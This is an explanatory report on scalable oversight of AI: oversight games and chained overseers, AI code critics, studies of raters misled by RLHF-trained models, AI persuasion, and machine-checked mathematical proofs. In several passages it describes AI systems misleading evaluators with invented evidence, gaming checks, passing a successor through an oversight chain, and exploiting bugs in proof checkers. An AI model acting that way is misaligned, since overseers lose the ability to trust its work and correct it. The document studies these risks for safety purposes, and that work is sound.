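|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden malicious change | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best of the four games, but a judge who picks a side at random already wins 50% of the time, so oversight has almost stopped working in all four. These estimates also assume that developers split the capability gap into the best number of steps.

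The exact figures deserve little weight. The models in the experiments had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolated. The researchers also told the models to play hostile roles, and the models may not have acted as a scheming system would. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but these were no harder for guards to detect.

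The trends may be more useful than the percentages. Guards gained more from general ability than opponents did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but opponents gained more in Backdoor Code. If these trends hold, making both sides more capable would help oversight in some tasks and harm it in others.

### How errors build up in a chain

Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain in which each trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one. The plan to let oversight labour keep pace with AI relies on this kind of chain. A single failure breaks it, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step.

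Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to both kinds of rating. The developers want to oversee a system 400 points more capable than their first guard. If they do this in four steps, each guard is 100 points less capable than the system it oversees, so the guard has a 300-point advantage and an 85% chance of success. The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.85⁴, or 52%.

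| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 89% | 31% |

Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but in this example a guard fails 9% of the time even against an equally capable system. With more than two steps, the added chances of failure outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

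Direct oversight of a system 1,200 points more capable than the first guard would succeed only 1% of the time. The best chain has six steps of 200 points and succeeds 19% of the time, which is much better but still far too low for a dangerous system. For a six-step chain to be 99% reliable, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time, which requires an advantage of about 1,100 points per step.

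The model may underestimate success, because developers can check a system several times before trusting it. Suppose they make three checks at each of the six steps, and any one check is enough to expose a problem. If the checks fail independently, success at each step rises from 76% to 98.6%, and success for the whole chain rises from 19% to 92%. But if all three checks miss the same problems, success for the whole chain stays at 19%. More checks would also raise more false alarms. The model may also overestimate success, because a hostile system that passes one step becomes the overseer at the next and could deliberately let its successor through.

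### How far the threshold can rise

In the same example, a single guard wins half its games against an opponent 400 points more capable. If the developers require 90% success, the opponent can be only 18 points more capable. For 99%, the guard would have to be about 400 points more capable than its opponent. The most dangerous systems may therefore need an overseer more capable than they are.

Better tools can help a guard oversee more capable systems. An AI critic that added 100 points to a guard's rating would let the guard oversee a system rated 100 points higher with the same success rate. To keep up with further progress, the tools would have to keep improving at least as fast as the systems' ability to get past them. Results from Mafia and Debate suggest this might happen, but results from Backdoor Code suggest it might not.

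People's unaided abilities improve slowly if at all, so nearly all of that improvement would have to come from their AI assistants. If people also stop checking objections they find hard to evaluate, as the weaker AI judges did, the assistants will in effect make the decisions.

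## AI critics, evidence displays and raters who were misled

An AI critic can also assist a person without a debate. This should work if flaws are easier to confirm than to find, as Christiano argued they are in computer code.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of stories and articles. In one example, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique objected that the story takes place in a video game.

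Saunders and colleagues had reviewers look for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight AI critiques that they could adopt, edit or ignore. Reviewers found about 50% more flaws with the critiques, but most of the extra flaws were minor, and reviewers might have accepted some false objections. The researchers therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers considered 73% of the objections from reviewers working alone valid, compared with 71% from those with critiques, so the critiques did not make reviewers much less selective.

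Even with the critic's help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that took about ten minutes at most. They could have found the flaws by reading closely, but their instructions were to read only as much as they needed. The critic mainly made up for limited attention, so the experiment reveals little about reviewers who couldn't understand the text.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

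A critic can only help with flaws it puts into words. To see how much the critiques left out, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries of the same text, then compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the second used the model's written critiques, which people rated for validity and severity. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking with larger models. On artificial tasks, they found a similar gap for logic problems but the opposite result for addition and reading questions.

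The model may have detected real flaws that it didn't express. Its estimates may also have relied on clues that aren't flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a contractor's writing style and guess that this person's summaries often have problems.

A warning without a reason is hard to use in oversight, because someone told only that a summary is probably flawed has nothing specific to check and must either trust the warning or ignore it. More encouragingly, larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to find flaws in.

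### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critics on code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find problems in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find.

In one critique, CriticGPT found a flaw in a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether a file's path started with those characters, so files in a folder with a similar name could get past the check. A programmer can confirm the flaw in a minute by trying "/safedir2", but might not have thought of it alone.

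CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialist knowledge.

However, both models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques found more real bugs but also made more false claims. A critic can therefore score well on planted bugs by raising many objections.

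Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft could delete or edit its comments and add their own. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, though they still invented more than people working without it. The reviewers often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they mainly filtered out false objections. According to The Decoder's *CriticGPT*, OpenAI said that people assessed code better with the critic's help in 60% of cases. If the critic made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

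OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and the reviewers may have believed some false objections. But the result suggests that critics can direct people to errors that an earlier reviewer missed.

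The programs in these tests were short, and McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs that arise from many lines working together. Such bugs would be harder for a critic to explain and for a person to confirm.

### Critics in everyday use

OpenAI has since built an automated reviewer into Codex, its coding system. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say the reason is that AI now produces more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reported that the reviewer examines every internal code change and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer works much better when it can look at the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines.

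ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a software vendor's summary of OpenAI's work, reports that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. OpenAI designed the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing more bugs, so that developers would keep paying attention to it.

These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many serious bugs get through. A developer who stopped reading code carefully might like the AI reviewer just as much. Trębacz lists such over-reliance as a new risk, along with models learning to game the checks. Because the same model writes and reviews the code, it may also miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

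Trębacz presents Codex's reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. Bodkin and colleagues wrote that no frontier company had a documented protocol for this in production. The reviewer is a counterexample only if review by a second copy of a model counts as scalable oversight.

### Answers trained to win approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell correct answers from convincing but wrong ones, this process may reward the wrong ones too.

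Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models, one that answered QuALITY reading questions and one that wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge a reading answer and could consult the story. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

Evaluators approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, although the work was barely more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from less than half to about two thirds on the reading questions, and from less than a third to almost half on the programming problems. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' work, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

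The untrained reading model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. The trained one argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of working out what the program did. Wen and colleagues had rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how evaluators checked programs. In one example, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones.

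However, the study is weak evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their own evidence partial, and in a LessWrong post with the same title they say they aren't questioning the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

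The bugs affect the study's findings about training more than its findings about evaluators, because people who could read the full story accepted most of the wrong answers, whatever had produced those answers. The debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues are now more convincing evidence that a model can learn to exploit its judge, though their judge was an AI.

### Evidence in place of a verdict

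An assistant's advice can also mislead the person it is meant to help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, studied how to prevent this. The goal was complementarity, meaning people and AI together do better than either would alone.

The researchers used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and measured confidence by how many of the usable runs agreed. The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual people were right about 75.1%.

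People were still more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. A majority vote of several people judged 71.3% of these correctly, and the AI judged 60.5% correctly. When the researchers used people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

They then tested what to show people checking the low-confidence sentences. When the AI was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were right at least 84% of the time, up from 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. This offset enough of the benefit that overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, had warned that a gain in average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that a person who is "spoon-fed"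 an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

Showing people only search results and selected quotations worked better. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Suppose a person is checking the claim that a bridge opened in 1932. If the assistant shows a quotation from the city archive that gives the date as 1934, the person can compare the dates and judge the source. If the assistant only says that the claim is probably accurate, the person has to decide how far to trust the assistant. Quotations can still mislead if the assistant leaves out the best evidence, but they give the person something to check.

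The researchers also showed people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. This made no significant difference, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. The arguments were long, and the model had no training in arguing both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate.

When several people voted after seeing the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. The accuracy figures imply roughly the following numbers of errors.

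| Method | Errors in 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 236 |
| AI, with people judging low-confidence sentences | 205 |
| AI, with people judging low-confidence sentences using evidence | 167 |

About 125 of the 167 remaining errors were in sentences that the method never sent to people, because the AI was confident about them. Even perfect human checking of the 280 sentences it did send would have left those errors in place. The method therefore depends on low confidence being a good sign of error. It would offer little protection against a scheming system that gave the same false answer every time.

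In a later round, unassisted people averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. Evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. So people can quickly improve at a learnable task without assistance, and assistance that helps beginners may harm experienced reviewers. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, is a risk for both groups.

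### What persuasive skill implies

An assistant that gives verdicts and reasons may also be very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The table shows how far human and AI persuaders moved these ratings, compared with an unrelated chat.

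| Human persuaders | Change with human | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 12.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 12.8 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 12.8 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 12.9 points |

Participants in the fourth experiment were asked to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers increased it by about 7 pence, so AI's advantage extended beyond stated opinions.

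AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the other side had lied or made things up.

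The participants were giving opinions on policies, which have no answer key, and they heard only one side, so these results don't show how often AI could persuade a reviewer to approve faulty work. They also don't show that persuasive systems are usually dishonest, since some of the AI models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

They do show that being persuaded, or feeling one has learned a lot, is poor evidence that an argument is true. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, persuasive skill helped judges only when each debater faced an equally skilled opponent. An assistant that argues alone has no opponent to expose its weak claims.

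AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who answered again five to ten months later. That fading is less reassuring for oversight, because a reviewer who is convinced for ten minutes can still approve a harmful code change. Limiting an assistant to the number of claims a person has time to check might help, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether their limits made people more accurate.

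### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Some researchers want to train specialised oversight assistants and score their explanations against facts instead of human approval. They argue that many problems in an AI system are hard to find but easy to confirm. If a program can confirm them, developers can use large amounts of computing power to train the assistant without a person rating each explanation.

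For example, an assistant might describe a neuron, a small unit inside an AI model, as "active when the text mentions a year". A second model reads the description and predicts where the neuron will be active in a set of texts. The description's score depends on how well these predictions match the neuron's recorded activity. If the neuron responds to years but not to prices, the description "active when the text mentions a number" gets a lower score because it leads the second model to wrongly predict activity at prices.

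In 2024, Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on descriptions that scored well by this method. It explained neurons better than GPT-4, which was probably much larger. This is hopeful for raising the oversight threshold, because it suggests that tools for explaining AI can improve faster than the general ability of the systems they explain.

The same approach can train assistants to search for bad behaviour. For instance, the assistant writes prompts that might lead a model to encourage self-harm, and another AI judges whether the model's replies encourage it. A person can then read the conversations the assistant finds, but if it finds none, the behaviour may still exist.

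Assistants can also learn to exploit these scores, for example by writing a description of a neuron that suits the model making the predictions but is unclear to a person. Supporters of the approach think this probably happens to some extent, although when they checked some descriptions by hand, the higher-scoring ones looked better to them.

Scoring an explanation is much harder when there is no record to compare it with. For example, a model might cheat in a way that fools expert programmers, or deliberately do poor work on safety research. Supporters hope to break such cases into simpler claims that they can check separately, but this would work only if the checked claims add up to a sound explanation of the whole.

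A model trained on the findings of the assistant that oversees it may learn to hide what the assistant looks for. Developers can reduce this risk by using the assistant only for audits, but they then lose a way to correct the model.

The most direct test of an oversight assistant is whether people who have used it can correctly answer new questions about the AI system. They might predict whether a coding agent will cheat on a task they haven't seen. If they have to answer and give their reasons without the assistant, the test measures something close to comprehension. Researchers can check the predictions by running the agent, but only in situations they can safely create.

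## Machine-checked proofs that no one has read

A computer can check some mathematical arguments completely, so people can accept the result without following the argument or trusting whoever produced it. The most important example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on November 20, 2026, by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model.

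Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*), which takes a complex number *s* and encodes information about the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, if this is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value.

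Instead of a paper, Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge put the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages, after first joking that it would exceed 250,000. Someone who read 20 pages a day would need about eight years to finish it. Alpöge may not have followed the whole argument himself, since he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*.

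Outsiders had good reason not to take Anthropic's word for the result, because the company had listed on the stock market the day before (戴 and 张, *黎曼猜想被证明了？*, a Chinese news report, 2026). Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually take months to accept a major proof. But on November 21, volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified this one, declaring "full confidence" that it was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

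Also on November 20, the president of the American Mathematical Society, Ravi Vakil, released a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on a more general form of the hypothesis for 12 years without AI. The draft was written for human readers and was more than 900 pages long, and Brian Conrad of Stanford University had spent months reviewing it. Within eight hours someone had used AI to find errors in it, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). Masullo and Conrad already knew of some gaps, so Conrad may have already found some of these errors. Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve the problems before mathematicians could accept the proof, IANS (2026) reported.

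### How Lean checks a proof

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, you write the claim and then the argument that if *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, then *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*). Lean expands this argument into elementary steps, and a program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. If you can't justify a step, you can write the placeholder "sorry", but Lean then lists it among the proof's assumptions.

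Lean's kernel rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it or how convincing it looks. Because any program can have bugs, Lean's developers also recommend exporting a proof and running it through external checkers written independently by other programmers.

Authors can build on existing formal proofs instead of starting from elementary steps. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Even so, writing formal proofs used to be extremely slow. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

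AI has made it practical to demand proofs that a computer can check. This is close to Christiano's argument that judges can send back work that is hard to evaluate. The AI does the extra work of making its argument checkable, and the judge can ignore anything that fails the check.

### The four checks

A program that runs without errors can still prove the wrong theorem. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for the Riemann proof.

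| Question | How the communities answered it | What people had to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis | The hypothesis and Lean's definitions |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | How to run the software |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement | What the programs compare |
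| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers examined the exported proof | Why the checkers are reliable |

Only the first question requires knowledge of number theory, but the other three still require technical skill and powerful computers. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project blogger to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code used up all the memory on the blogger's own computer. Anthropic then lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Using Anthropic's hardware makes the check less independent.

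An outsider, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, checked the Riemann proof on the university's servers and published the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An external checker called nanoda also accepted the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems relied on. Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run these checks, but published the scripts so that anyone could repeat them.

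Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic then proved the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Luke Sernau posted the proof on November 25, and Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted it.

A file containing a valid proof can also contain harmful code. Lean is a full programming language, and the Xena Project post warns that AI-written code could in theory delete all the files on a computer that compiles it. The author therefore compiled the Fermat code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do. The communities ran their checkers on an exported copy of the Riemann proof that contained no runnable code.

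### The lines that people have to read

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to write on one line. For every complex number *s*:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} and *s* ≠ 1, then Re(*s*) = ½.

If the line that gives the specification is wrong, 17 million lines of valid proof may establish the wrong thing. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a person must read to know what the release proves, including its claims about a wider family of functions.

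An expert could easily overlook the need for the condition *s* ≠ 1. In ordinary mathematics, ζ(1) has no value, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean's definition of ζ(1) involves dividing by zero, which Lean treats as 0, and this gives ζ(1) ≈ −0.977. If ζ(1) had happened to be 0, then without the condition, the number 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes.

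David Loeffler's first version left out the condition, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed this out. The omission was harmless because the value Lean assigns isn't 0. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the construction in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. People had written and published this statement before the proof existed, so Claude couldn't make its task easier by changing the statement.

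Computers can help people understand a specification by running tests that each produce a concrete case a reader can understand. Artificial Wasteland removed conditions from a statement of the Riemann hypothesis one at a time and used Lean to prove the effect of each removal. Without the condition about negative even numbers, for example, the statement is false because ζ(−2) = 0.

Some mistakes in a specification are easy to notice because they make the statement impossible to prove. The Xena Project post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it in a sound system. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the statement were restricted to positive integers but covered only exponents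 below 100, an AI could prove it and every checker would accept the proof.

A description of a proof can also overstate the result. *The Footprint Moved* reports that Artificial Wasteland used the Xena Project's questions to check 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the website claimed more than the files proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that anyone can name a statement "TheRiemannHypothesis", whatever it means.

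The Riemann hypothesis also has an unusually short specification. Its one line depends on other definitions, such as that of ζ, which experts had already vetted in Mathlib. The Xena Project post describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, which would take more than 90 hours to read at a minute per line. One person who posted about the proof knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

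That evidence is better for detecting some errors than others. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if the list contained an extra object that wasn't a simple group, the statement that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true. A person would have to read the definitions to notice that error.

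AI can run into the limits of human comprehension even in mathematics. People need to understand the definitions, even if they don't need to understand long proofs, and AI can produce definitions faster than people can read them. Lean's creator writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that members of the Lean community are proposing mathematical libraries of more than a billion lines.

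### OpenAI's 722 papers

A month before the Riemann proof, OpenAI published a much larger collection of results with much less checking. OpenAI said that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by September 21, less than four weeks after its training began (OpenAI, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI sorted its results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026).

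At Leike's figure of 12 hours per paper, one referee would need more than four years of full-time work to review all 722. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the company's model used the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on the average result.

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. According to the Xena Project post, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem in roughly 38 of 290 cases, or 13%. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would have treated an unchecked result as certain.

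Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Human readers can easily miss a small mistake like this, which a kernel would probably catch. The retractions don't show how many of the remaining papers are wrong, because nobody has checked them all.

Even when the code does prove the main theorem, it may not follow the argument in the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An AI translating a paper into Lean can replace a faulty step with one that works. The theorem is still proved if its statement is right, but people who study the paper may be learning an argument that no machine has checked.

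Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers all possible texts, so experts can still agree on what one short statement means. But it suggests that software can't match statements to intentions in every case.

### When the checker is wrong

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it.

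Lean's kernel had failed to check certain parts of a complicated kind of definition. Someone who exploited this gap could prove a contradiction, and from that any statement, including a false one. De Moura (2026) says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report.

A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed. The official kernel never checked one part of the disproof, and that part contained an expression that the old nanoda would accept. Kumar thought this was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A capable AI that knows a flaw in each of two checkers can construct a proof that exploits both, so adding checkers gives less protection against a scheming system than against honest mistakes.

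In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) criticises Lean for putting so much complicated machinery in its kernel. He wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. So independent checkers do help, although the Collatz proof got past one.

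Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a flaw in how Lean handled text, found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The flaw made Lean display check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Running other checkers on an exported proof gives some protection against such errors.

Lean's developers responded to the kernel bugs by building checkers with proofs of their own reliability. One is con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that sets can represent it without contradiction. This rules out programming errors like the one behind the Collatz disproof, provided that set theory is consistent and the software that runs con-leche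 works properly. To reduce the risk from faulty software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, creating another checker called con-ron.

Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Con-leche's acceptance counts as evidence even though Claude wrote con-leche and helped produce the proof, because people can read the statement of what con-leche guarantees, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof of that guarantee. Checkers written by other programmers also accepted the Riemann proof. An error could in principle get past all of these checks, but that is very unlikely.

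There is also little sign that AI systems are trying to cheat in this way. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. However, the same models that make large formal proofs practical have become much better at finding bugs, so the checkers need to improve as well.

### Whether certainty is enough

Thomas Hales, writing a month before the Riemann proof, said that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". By that standard, a formal proof can serve its main purpose without anyone understanding it. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true but doesn't need to know why. The Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the Riemann proof on this basis, though they said they looked forward to work explaining its ideas.

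Mathematicians have changed their standards of proof because of computers before. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), earlier technological challenges moved those standards closer to those of the natural sciences, which accept well-designed experiments as well as theoretical arguments.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think this leaves out something essential. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proofs should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share the ideas in them. A proof is valuable partly because you can, in principle, go through it yourself, which gives you a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't rest on someone else's word.

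De Toffoli and Duede's argument is more convincing about understanding than about certainty. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the Riemann proof through several checkers, which means trusting software but not Alpöge or Anthropic. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already rely on one another for results outside their own fields, and that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. But no checker can provide the insight that mathematicians hoped to gain from a proof. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

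In August, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted "proof indigestion", in which AI produces proofs faster than mathematicians can absorb them (Tao, 2026). His *Mathematics in the age of AI* divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and building it into the standard theory of the field. AI greatly speeds up the first two, but the later stages depend on people.

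Better writing by AI may not solve this. Tao points out that readers can often tell where to slow down because human authors leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful explanation. A polished AI paper can make the hardest step look as routine as the rest. Clear exposition is also a vaguer goal than a valid proof, so a system trained to write explanations that people like could give them a false sense of understanding.

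People have begun trying to understand the Riemann proof. Rubinstein has used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to its main ideas, but the November 22 version still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not fully prove. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

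Other AI proofs have been easier to understand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that in October experts worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of Riemann's claim. Anthropic reports that after an earlier result about the zeta function, Claude volunteered to write a paper, which Alpöge and a colleague studied while Claude worked with another employee on the Lean version. AI developers can therefore offer both a paper that people can study and a machine-checked proof, at least when the argument is short enough for people to follow.

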